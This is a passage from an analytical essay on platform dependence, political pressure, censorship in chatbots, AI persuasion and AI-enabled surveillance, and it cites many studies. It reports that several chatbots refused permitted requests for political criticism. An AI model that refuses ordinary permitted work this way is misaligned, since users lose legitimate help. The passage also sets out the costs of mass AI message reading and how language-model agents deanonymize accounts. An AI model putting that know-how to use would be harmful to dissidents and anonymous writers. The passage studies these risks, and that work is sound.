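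Platforms can improve quickly if they want to. The Egyptian company Elharefa raised its Fairwork score from 1 to 8 by making 14 changes to its terms, including adding an appeals process and a minimum wage policy. Fairwork adds that someone still has to check whether the new rules help workers in practice. They may not, because 40% of the 776 workers in its survey did not know about appeals processes, even though half of the platforms had one. Online work was the main source of income for 58% of those surveyed, and 31% had at some point not been paid for work they had done.

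Workers on location-based platforms are not obviously better off. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report reveals best and worst practices in the platform economy* (2025) describes Fairwork's ratings of 11 American platforms, including Uber, DoorDash and Instacart. Only ShiftMed, which finds shifts for healthcare staff, could ensure that its workers earned the minimum wage after costs.

### Whether dependent workers obey

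An employer that uses its power to hold down pay has less left to threaten workers with, so low pay doesn't necessarily make workers politically obedient. An employer that wants obedience needs to give workers something they can't get elsewhere. The warehouse worker in the earlier example stood to lose 2,000 a month if she was sacked. If the warehouse cut her pay to 100 more than she would get in benefits, she would lose only 100 a month, so she could say what she liked about the government.

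Some Russian employers have tried to influence their workers' voting. Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi (2014), in *Political Machines at Work*, studied this practice in the December 2011 parliamentary election. In a survey of 922 firms, 24% of managers said they had allowed some political activity at work, such as endorsing a party or handing out campaign material. In a separate national survey, 25% of employees said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted, and 11% said it had tried to influence which party they chose. One mining company reportedly made its workers vote at work with absentee ballots and threatened to sack those who refused.

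Employees may not want to tell a pollster that their job depends on voting, so Frye and colleagues also asked indirectly. They gave one group a list of three harmless items, such as the state of the Russian economy, and asked how many, but not which, would affect their job security, benefits or income in the coming year. A second group got the same list plus a fourth item, their decision to vote in the election. The first group chose 1.76 items on average and the second chose 1.91. Because the groups were random, the difference of 0.15 implies that about 15% of employees thought their job, benefits or income depended on whether they voted.

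Pressure was more common where people had fewer alternatives. In towns dominated by a single company, 41.3% of employees reported it, compared with 20.2% elsewhere, after adjusting for other differences. Firms that provided benefits such as housing, childcare or medical insurance were 8 percentage points more likely to campaign among their workers. A worker's income made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that obedience depends on what people stand to lose rather than on how poor they are.

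Employers also depended on the state. State-owned firms had a 38% probability of campaigning at work, against 14% for other firms, and companies that sold to the state were also more likely to do it. A government may therefore be able to pressure workers just by pressuring their employers. A ride-hailing company that needs a city licence, or a labelling company that wants a government contract, could be in a similar position, and would have better records on its workers. In the republic of Mari El, an energy company sent people to the polling station to note which employees came to vote, and a platform could get much the same list from its drivers' phones.

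These surveys mostly measured what employers tried to do. Workers who reported pressure were more likely to report voting, but companies may have concentrated on people who would have voted anyway. Getting someone to the polling station is easier than controlling what they do inside it, although a third of Russian workers thought their employer could find out how they had voted. The University of Oxford's *Voter Mobilization Work* summarises surveys in eight low- and middle-income countries, where pressure at work could raise turnout but also put off other voters, many of whom thought it was wrong.

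Employers also mobilise workers politically in democracies. Reuter, Frye and Szakonyi cite research on this in Chile, Bulgaria and the modern United States. In 2020 Uber used its app to show drivers in California messages supporting Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let platforms keep treating them as contractors. Some drivers sued, arguing that this was illegal political pressure. The measure passed, but that doesn't show that the messages worked, since most of the people who voted for it did not drive for Uber.

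An experiment in Brazil provides better evidence that dependence itself affects how people behave. The semi-arid northeast has frequent droughts, and many poor households there ask local politicians for help with water, medicine or medical treatment. In 2012, an election year, 21.3% of the people in the study asked a candidate for such help. Politicians granted about half of the requests, and often favoured people who supported them in return. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, arranged for randomly chosen households to get a cistern holding up to 16,000 litres of water.

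The cisterns reduced the share of people who asked politicians for private favours by 3.0 percentage points, or 17%. The result held even when the researchers left out requests for water. The whole effect came from people who probably already had an arrangement with a politician, whose requests fell by 10.9 points. Requests also fell in the year after the election, when nobody was campaigning.

The cisterns also seem to have changed votes. The ballot was secret, but the researchers knew which electronic voting machine each person used, and some machines happened to serve more people with new cisterns than others in the same polling place. By comparing the machines' results, they estimated that a cistern made a person 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor running for re-election. They do not regard this as proof that people had been voting out of dependence, but they ruled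 out several other explanations, such as politicians claiming credit for the cisterns.

The Brazilian experiment assigned cisterns at random, so it is stronger evidence than the Russian surveys. It also shows that a fairly small alternative can make a difference, since a household with a cistern is still poor. But the Brazilian voters often knew the politicians personally, and the politicians could reward them for their support. Drivers have no such relationship with the people who run an app, who may not care how drivers vote. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that people can turn dependence into political support, but only if they set out to do it.

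### Benefits that depend on software

People who live on state benefits can have even fewer alternatives than platform workers. A driver who loses her Uber account may be able to work for Lyft, but someone who is denied benefits can't apply to another government. If software decides who is eligible and how much they get, one bad rule can affect everyone who depends on the system.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented example, although its software was simple and did not involve AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income people reported while claiming benefits with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not seem to match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system often spread the yearly income evenly across the year. For example, a woman might have earned $2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the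 next six, correctly reporting no income. Averaging made it look as though she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, including while she was claiming benefits, so the government told her to pay money back. People in her position had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old.

In 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated in this way. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that the responsible minister had used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power. This gave other recipients a reason not to complain publicly.

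Robodebt applied the same wrong rule to everyone. Uniformity is supposed to be an advantage of software over human discretion, but an official who looked at each file would have noticed that many of these people had been out of work for part of the year. The uniformity also helped to end the scheme, because once the government had conceded that averaging could not justify one woman's debt, it had little hope of defending hundreds of thousands of others based on the same calculation. The claimants could not go on strike or take their business elsewhere. They won with the help of lawyers, journalists and judges, who did not depend on the benefits agency for their income.

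## Search engines, feeds and chatbots as gatekeepers of information

Journalists could help the victims of Robodebt only because the public saw their reports. News now often reaches people through a search engine, a social media feed or a chatbot, and the company that runs it decides what they see first and what they never see. Social media is the main source of news for a quarter of American adults, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

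Chatbots have a very large audience, but most people don't yet use them for news. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, only 7% of respondents said they used a chatbot for news weekly, though 15% of those under 25 did. Both shares are probably higher now. People also pick up political information when they ask a chatbot about a tax, a war or a homework question, which they may not count as news.

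### Ranking, selecting and answering

Suppose a woman wants to know why her local hospital has closed its maternity ward. A search engine gives her a list of pages, perhaps from the health ministry, a local newspaper and a nurses' union. The search company's power comes mainly from choosing their order, because people tend to click on results near the top. But she can still see who wrote each page and scroll down to the union's page if it is ranked low.

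A feed shows her posts without her asking for them. If she doesn't follow the union, she will see its post only if the software selects it, and otherwise she may never learn that anyone disputes the ministry's account. She is also unlikely to notice that the post is missing, since everyone's feed is different. Gauthier and colleagues compared what the same users of X saw in its algorithmic feed and in its chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow. In 2023, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. The algorithmic feed made people less likely to see the news posts, even though X had not deleted any of them.

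A chatbot writes a single answer. It might explain that the ward closed because of a staff shortage and leave out the union's claim that the ministry had cut the budget. The woman would see a complete, fluent paragraph with no sign that anything was missing. Links to sources help if she opens them. Many search engines now put an AI-written answer above their list of pages, so the same company may both rank the sources and summarise them.

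### Where someone can change a chatbot's answers

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by processing huge amounts of it. The company that makes the model chooses this training data and can leave out sources it dislikes. A government can also affect the data without contacting the company, by removing criticism from the web and publishing a lot of its own material. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of training text and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. These documents made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in the collection, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

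The company then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. If the raters mark down criticism of the president, this training makes the model less likely to produce it.

Fine-tuning takes time and money, but a company can rewrite a chatbot's hidden instructions in minutes. The model receives these instructions, a page or more of text, at the start of every conversation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. The change was easy to spot because it was so clumsy, but an instruction to describe a minister's critics a little less favourably might have gone unnoticed for months.

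Finally, a company can add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's question or the model's answer and can block it. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that some questions to Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot, trigger a message suggesting a change of topic, and the earlier conversation then disappears from the user's history.

Chinese law covers most of these points. Rules issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and make companies responsible for using lawful training data, screening out illegal content and retraining models that produce it. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before they launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The state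 can therefore shape the answers without writing them, by holding companies responsible for them as it already does with social media.

### Censorship that reaches the answers

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

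False answers are harder for users to notice than refusals, which show that something is missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. Some of the inaccurate answers may have been ordinary mistakes, which models are more likely to make about subjects that rarely appear in their training data.

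Chinese models might also refuse more often because they learn from Chinese text, which has been censored for decades, but this is probably not the main reason. If it were, one would expect a model to refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between languages was far smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals. Still, the rules are the most likely explanation, because the law requires these companies to restrict political content and regulators check that they do.

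This influence also reaches American chatbots. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, a model made by Meta, extra training on 6,400 documents from Chinese state media. Nearly 80% of the time, its answers in Chinese about the country's politics were then more favourable to the government than the original model's. They also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English, and human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the main languages of countries with less press freedom. That last result is only a correlation, but the Llama experiment shows how it could happen. A government that controls its own press may be able to influence foreign chatbots without their developers' cooperation.

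Companies may also apply a government's speech laws to people who live outside its borders. In a test run from Australia, the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions, asked ten commercial models for political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning usually mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch, which did not apply to a user in Australia. There is no evidence that any of these governments asked for these refusals.

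### How far chatbots and feeds change minds

Control over answers matters politically only if the answers affect what people think or do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can change political opinions, using 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with one of 19 models instructed to win them over to one side, and then rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the typical set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

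Models were most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, so a persuader doesn't seem to need detailed information about each person. Training made more difference than personal information. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose every reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger version of GPT-4o. They estimated that the best combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, but that almost 30% of the factual claims the model made would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

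*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the models had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which suggests that they were more persuasive because they made more claims in the time available. Participants mostly could not tell which of those claims were true.

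The effects fade over several months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points when researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. A campaign that gets one conversation with each voter in the spring would therefore have little of the effect left by the autumn.

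The owner of a popular chatbot can have many more conversations than that. Suppose each one moves a person by 10 points, 40% of the effect survives each month, and the person has one such conversation a month. Just after the latest conversation, the total effect approaches

10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points,

and it drops to about 6.7 points just before the next one. Later conversations would probably do less than this, because the person would already have heard the best arguments. But fading is much less of a limit on a company that people talk to every week than on a campaign that reaches them once.

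Attention may be a tighter limit. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and few people would choose to spend nine minutes of their free time arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. The experiments also measured agreement with policies rather than compliance. Someone who has come to support a policy has no reason to resist it, but we can infer little from these results about whether AI could make people obey a government they still dislike.

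Feeds get attention more easily, since people open them anyway. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Their party loyalties and their hostility to the other party did not change.

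Users who switched the algorithm off did not move back, probably because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see in the chronological feed. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. It is also possible that the minority who had chosen X's chronological feed react differently from other users.

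Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to apply their own ranking to the X feeds of 1,256 people. A language model scored each political post for traits such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. People who saw fewer high-scoring posts for a week felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

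*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a longer test with smaller results. It tried five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Hostility between parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on average, and the rankings had no detectable effect on knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that changed the feed on everyone's phone could have more influence. Even so, the experiments give little reason to think that a feed can turn opponents of a government into supporters within a few months. AI has clearly made it possible, though, for software to sort posts by their political meaning, which used to require a person to read them.

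### Whether people look for what a censor hides

In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing a free tool for accessing the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used the tool, and almost none of the others spent time on the foreign news sites that China blocks. Access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information, so it had little effect on their beliefs.

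Some students also received temporary encouragement to read foreign news, including quizzes that paid for correct answers. They kept reading it after the encouragement ended. They learned more about events that the government censors, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. They told other students only a little of what they had learned.

So the students had little demand for censored information, but they cared about it once they had seen it. Apparently they didn't know what they were missing, or didn't expect it to be worth the trouble. A government can therefore tolerate some leaks if most people never look for blocked articles, especially when the determined minority who find them rarely tell the others.

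This makes what a gatekeeper shows people by default more important. Like the quizzes, a chatbot could show a user a fact she would never have searched for, in her own language and with no extra effort. It could also leave the fact out, and she would have no reason to look for it. Pan and Xu say of their own questions that people who already know about Liu Xiaobo may ask a Chinese chatbot about him just to test it, but someone who is merely curious could come away believing that he was a Japanese scientist.

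The Beijing students had grown up with censorship, and the news sites they ignored had never been part of their lives. People may behave differently when a government takes away something they use every day.

### Rival models and models anyone can download

Competition gives users some protection, because companies don't all make the same choices. In the Oversight Board's test, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any of the requests for political criticism, so a user whose chatbot had refused to write a flyer could have got one from either. A company whose censorship was obvious would also risk losing customers.

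But people have to notice a problem before they can switch, and a slightly favourable summary of a government's record is harder to notice than an outright refusal to answer. Rival models may also share the same bias if they have all learned from the same state media. Competition is a weaker defence against a determined state than against a biased owner, because a state can regulate every chatbot in its territory, as China does, and keep others out. China began to block ChatGPT in February 2023.

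Another difficulty, raised by Hackenburg and colleagues in their 2026 study, is that the maker of the best model could decide which positions it will argue for, even if two rival campaigns had equal access to it. This would give the maker influence over the contest that neither campaign could remove unless another company offered a model nearly as persuasive.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the company's hidden instructions or filters. The company can't take the copies back or see what people ask them. However, the copies keep whatever the model learned from its training data and fine-tuning. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an app built on one in Europe or Africa could carry Chinese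 censorship to people who have never heard of the original model.

People with the right skills can retrain a model to remove such habits. Pan and Xu, for example, tested a version of Llama 2 that someone had altered to be "uncensored". Propagandists can retrain models too, and the small model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o shows that they don't need a large company's resources. Serving millions of people with a model is harder. According to *AI's Political Impact*, a country running open-weight models at scale still needs either its own data centres, built with chips that major powers control, or a commercial cloud provider.

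Students in the Beijing experiment would not use a free tool to read foreign news, which suggests that few people would install a language model on a laptop in case their usual chatbot has left something out. Open-weight models are probably most valuable to journalists, researchers and small companies, who can use them to check the large services or to build alternatives for everyone else.

### Control over the phone and the app store

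Alternatives help only if people can reach them, and a government can restrict access to a platform without changing its content. Russia has done this with messaging apps, which are also a major source of news there. Telegram had almost 96 million users in Russia in early 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as both a tool for propaganda and a source of uncensored information. Both the Kremlin and opposition politicians had channels on it.

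The Russian state has been moving people to Max, a messenger developed by the technology company VK. Every smartphone and tablet sold in Russia must have Max installed, and people need it to use the government's public services portal, according to IntelliNews' *Move to block Telegram is a major escalation of Russia's digital crackdown*. An AFP report in Dawn, *Russia's Max* (2026), says Max has no encryption, which has led critics to fear that the state will read people's messages. If users share that fear, they may censor themselves.

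At the same time, the Russian authorities made the alternatives to Max harder to use. In February 2026 they ordered a full block on WhatsApp and slowed Telegram, as Digital Rights Monitor reported in *Russia blocks WhatsApp and Telegram, promotes state-backed app Max* (2026). They said both companies had failed to store data in Russia and to cooperate with the police on fraud and terrorism. In April they fully blocked Telegram too. In July the main mobile carriers agreed to stop charging for data used on Max, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

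The campaign has partly worked. By July, Max reached more people each month than any other messenger in Russia, with Telegram second, according to the business newspaper Vedomosti (*Max стал крупнейшим мессенджером по месячному охвату в России*, 2026). In September, a regional official in Tatarstan said Max had 89 million registered users and acknowledged that this was a result of the restrictions, but added that fewer people would have joined if the app were really inconvenient (Vechernyaya Kazan, *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров*).

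Many Russians have also kept their old apps. Telegram still works through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a user's traffic is going. Its founder, Pavel Durov, has said that about 65 million people in Russia still use it, though he has an interest in giving a high number. DFRLab's *The domestic Russian 'super-app' that could create cross-border security risks* (2026) cites his figure and also reports that some Russian officials distrust Max so much that they install it on a separate phone. Antipov's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026) reported a steeper fall in June, of nearly half for both apps. But in October WhatsApp's audience on Android phones grew for the first time since the blocks began, and Telegram's was growing too, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026).

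Russians have gone to more trouble to keep Telegram than the students in Beijing did to read foreign news. They already had friends, work groups and favourite channels there, so they knew what they would lose. The state would have found it much easier to keep them from an app they had never tried. But even a block that people can get around does harm. Independent journalists told the Committee to Protect Journalists that it would become harder to stay connected to their audiences and to report securely (*Russian independent journalists fear MAX app, new online restrictions will hinder reporting*, 2026).

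In October 2025, the US government got an app removed from Apple's App Store without passing a law or blocking the app itself. ICEBlock let people report sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants, and warned other users nearby. The Justice Department demanded that Apple remove it, and Apple did so the same day. Officials argued the app put agents at risk of attack, and Apple said law enforcement had given it information about safety risks. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, replied that ICEBlock was no different from apps that warn drivers about speed traps. Apple and Google also removed similar apps.

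Removing an app from the store prevents new users from getting it and the developer from sending out updates, but the app stays on phones that already have it. For most iPhone users in the United States, the App Store is the only practical source of apps, so Apple's decision alone was enough to cut off most new users on iPhones. Android users can install apps from elsewhere, and websites remain available on both kinds of phone. Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app that collected videos of immigration arrests, but its website stayed online.

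Aaron sued federal officials in December 2025, arguing that they had violated the First Amendment by pressuring Apple to suppress lawful speech. A ruling in his favour could stop officials from making such demands, but it would not by itself require Apple to restore the app, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies.

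## How AI turns scattered records into surveillance

AI matters to surveillance mainly because it can analyse records after they are collected. Phones record where people go, and cameras, shops, banks and government offices keep records too, but nobody ever looks at most of them. London is full of cameras, as Ball (2026) points out in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, but hardly anyone watches the footage, even after a bicycle is stolen. A little over a decade ago, the US National Security Agency was collecting far more data than it could analyse. When it had to justify the programme to Congress, it could point only to a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

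### Five steps from a record to an arrest

Suppose a woman goes to a demonstration against a new pipeline. A camera films her face, an app on her phone sends her location to an advertising company, and that evening she writes about the demonstration on a forum under a false name. Collecting this data produces three records with nothing obvious in common. To learn about her, someone has to link them by working out that the face, the phone and the username belong to one person, and who she is. They then have to interpret what the records mean. If she wrote "we should shut the place down", she might have meant it as a threat, a plan for a sit-in or just a complaint. The police can't visit everyone who was there, so they have to rank people by how much attention each one deserves. Finally they act, perhaps by questioning her, arresting her or adding her to a watchlist.

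Each of these steps used to need many people, and a shortage at one step made the others much less useful. A police force with a million photographs of strangers can't do much with the photographs until it can identify the people in them.

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and looks for stored photographs with similar numbers. Police with a picture of a stranger used to have to find somebody who knew her, or stop her and ask for her papers. Now they can search a database of photographs, even if she carries no papers. In 2019 the surveillance system in the Moscow metro identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated on his own. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), Glukhin took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in 2023 that mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards violates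 the right to privacy, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court.

Location records are also hard to keep anonymous. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Anyone who knows four places where the woman has been, and when, can probably pick out her phone in such records and see where else it went.

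But a face or a phone only shows where someone was, and to learn what she thinks, a government usually has to read what she writes. Until recently that took human readers, because computers could search for particular words but were poor at telling a threat from a joke. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that a language model can work directly from posts, reports and transcripts, and can link them by content and style even when they share no identifier. Older tools linked records that shared a name, phone number or other identifier, and analysts first had to sort the information into categories. With a language model, an analyst can also start with a trait instead of a person, and ask who in a collection of messages is likely to join a protest. The model may well produce a list of names even without good evidence for them.

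Software can also help with the last step. During the covid pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to travel or enter public places. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan Province were trying to withdraw their money after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them from traveling to protest, so the officials didn't have to arrest them.

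### What it costs to read everyone's messages

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten thousand tokens are about 7,500 English words, which is more than most people write in a day. Suppose a government wants to read that much from each of a million people every day, and pays $0.10 per million tokens. The cost is

1,000,000 people × 10,000 tokens = 10 billion tokens

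10 billion tokens × $0.10 per million = $1,000 a day.

A person needs about half an hour to read 7,500 words, so human readers would need 500,000 hours to do the same job. If they worked eight-hour shifts, the government would have to employ 62,500 of them, or one for every 16 people it watched. At $5 an hour, they would cost $2.5 million a day.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact price. Some models cost far more than $0.10 per million tokens, but even at $10 the bill would be $100,000 a day, a twenty-fifth of what the human readers would cost. A government could also use a cheap model for everyone and an expensive one for the few thousand people whose messages looked interesting. (These figures leave out the cost of collecting and storing the messages, of the notes the model writes about them, and of paying people to act on the results.)

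At the end of the 1980s, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees, not counting informants, in a country of about 16 million. To read 7,500 words a day from every East German, it would have needed a million readers, eleven times its staff. A language model could do it for $16,000 a day at $0.10 per million tokens. Staffing also limited American surveillance of dissidents. During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security.

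AI can read records with little human labour, which could make it practical to enforce laws that no police force could have enforced before. A Chinese law that took effect in 2026 forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could realistically do the work of enforcing a law this broad. Their claim is a prediction, and families can still talk at home where nothing records them.

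A government also has to obtain messages before a model can read them. End-to-end encryption, which apps such as Signal use, lets only the sender and recipient read the text, unless someone else gets into one of their phones or joins the conversation. Russia's promotion of the messaging app Max, which reportedly has no encryption, would matter more if the state had the resources to read everything people write there.

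### Finding the person behind an anonymous account

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the person behind an online account. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, where people describe their careers under their real names. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each user and access to the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might have needed hours.

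These people had never tried to hide, so they were easier to identify than most anonymous users would be. A larger test by Lermen and colleagues is more informative because it compared methods. They started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They measured each method's precision (the share of its answers that are right) and recall (the share of people it correctly matches). At 99% precision, an older method that compared details such as employers, cities and programming languages had a recall of 0.1%. A quick AI comparison of whole profiles raised this to 4.4%. When language models then read the most likely candidates and checked the best one, recall reached 45.1%.

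People who write more are much easier to match. In another test, the researchers split people's Reddit comments about films into two sets, as if they came from different accounts, and gave the models only those comments. At 90% precision, the method matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models on 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had talked about themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models identified the person behind 47% to 48% of the interviews. The models also rated their own confidence. In six of the set-ups, between 18% and 45% of all the models' answers were right, but 89% to 97% of their most confident answers were. Someone with thousands of answers could therefore use the ratings to discard most of the wrong ones without checking any by hand.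 Masking names in the transcripts gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, at least one model still succeeded 85.3% of the time after masking.

Real interviews have proved harder to match to people. Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with identifying details removed, and Wen and Li could verify a match for only 43 of them (3.4%). The success rate was much higher among scientists who had described their past research. Lermen and colleagues' agent seems to have identified 9 out of 33, and *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports six matches among the scientists. Scientists have often published papers about the projects they describe, while a nurse talking about her shift has probably left nothing comparable on the web.

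Most people who have written only a little under a false name are therefore probably still hard to identify. But at Lermen and colleagues' prices, trying to identify 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, so a government could afford to try them all even if many attempts failed. The people it identified would tend to be those who write a lot and have a public life, as many journalists and organisers do.

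### Records the US government buys and uses

In the United States, the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over someone's location history. The Supreme Court decided this in 2018, in a case where the authorities had obtained 127 days of location data without a warrant, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). In June 2026 the Court extended the rule to much shorter periods. But many apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell this data. As Just Security explains, government agencies hold that the rule applies only when they force a company to hand over records, and that they therefore need no warrant for records they buy.

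The FBI buys Americans' location data from brokers. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress in March 2026 that these purchases had "led to some valuable intelligence for us", as Tech Newsday reported in *FBI resumes buying Americans’ location data from brokers for investigations* (2026). Journalists have reported that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

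One of the intelligence agencies' own reports, which CBS News covered in *U.S. intelligence acquires "significant amount" of Americans' personal data, concerning report finds*, warned that such data could expose people's private behaviour, social connections and speech. In September 2026 the office that oversees the agencies published its first report on the data they buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require the same openness from federal law enforcement, including the FBI.

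The immigration agency ICE has gone furthest in linking different kinds of records, judging by the examples in Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*. Its agents use one app to scan people's faces. Another, made by Palantir, takes addresses, photographs and health records from data on 79 million people in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and helps the agency decide where to conduct raids. ICE has also bought a tool that can show which phones were at a protest and where they went afterwards.

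There is also some evidence that AI is being used to interpret what people write. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department had launched a programme called "Catch and Revoke", which would use AI to help review the social media posts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of sympathy with terrorism after Hamas' attack on Israel. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian warns that such a system might take a post out of context, for example when someone has only shared another person's words.

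It is less clear how much agencies use language models on the data they buy. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) says the government wants to do this. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) warned that AI could turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, and refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon has responded that law and policy already forbid such surveillance, but this assurance doesn't cover its purchases of commercial data, which it doesn't count as surveillance.

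### AI in China's security agencies

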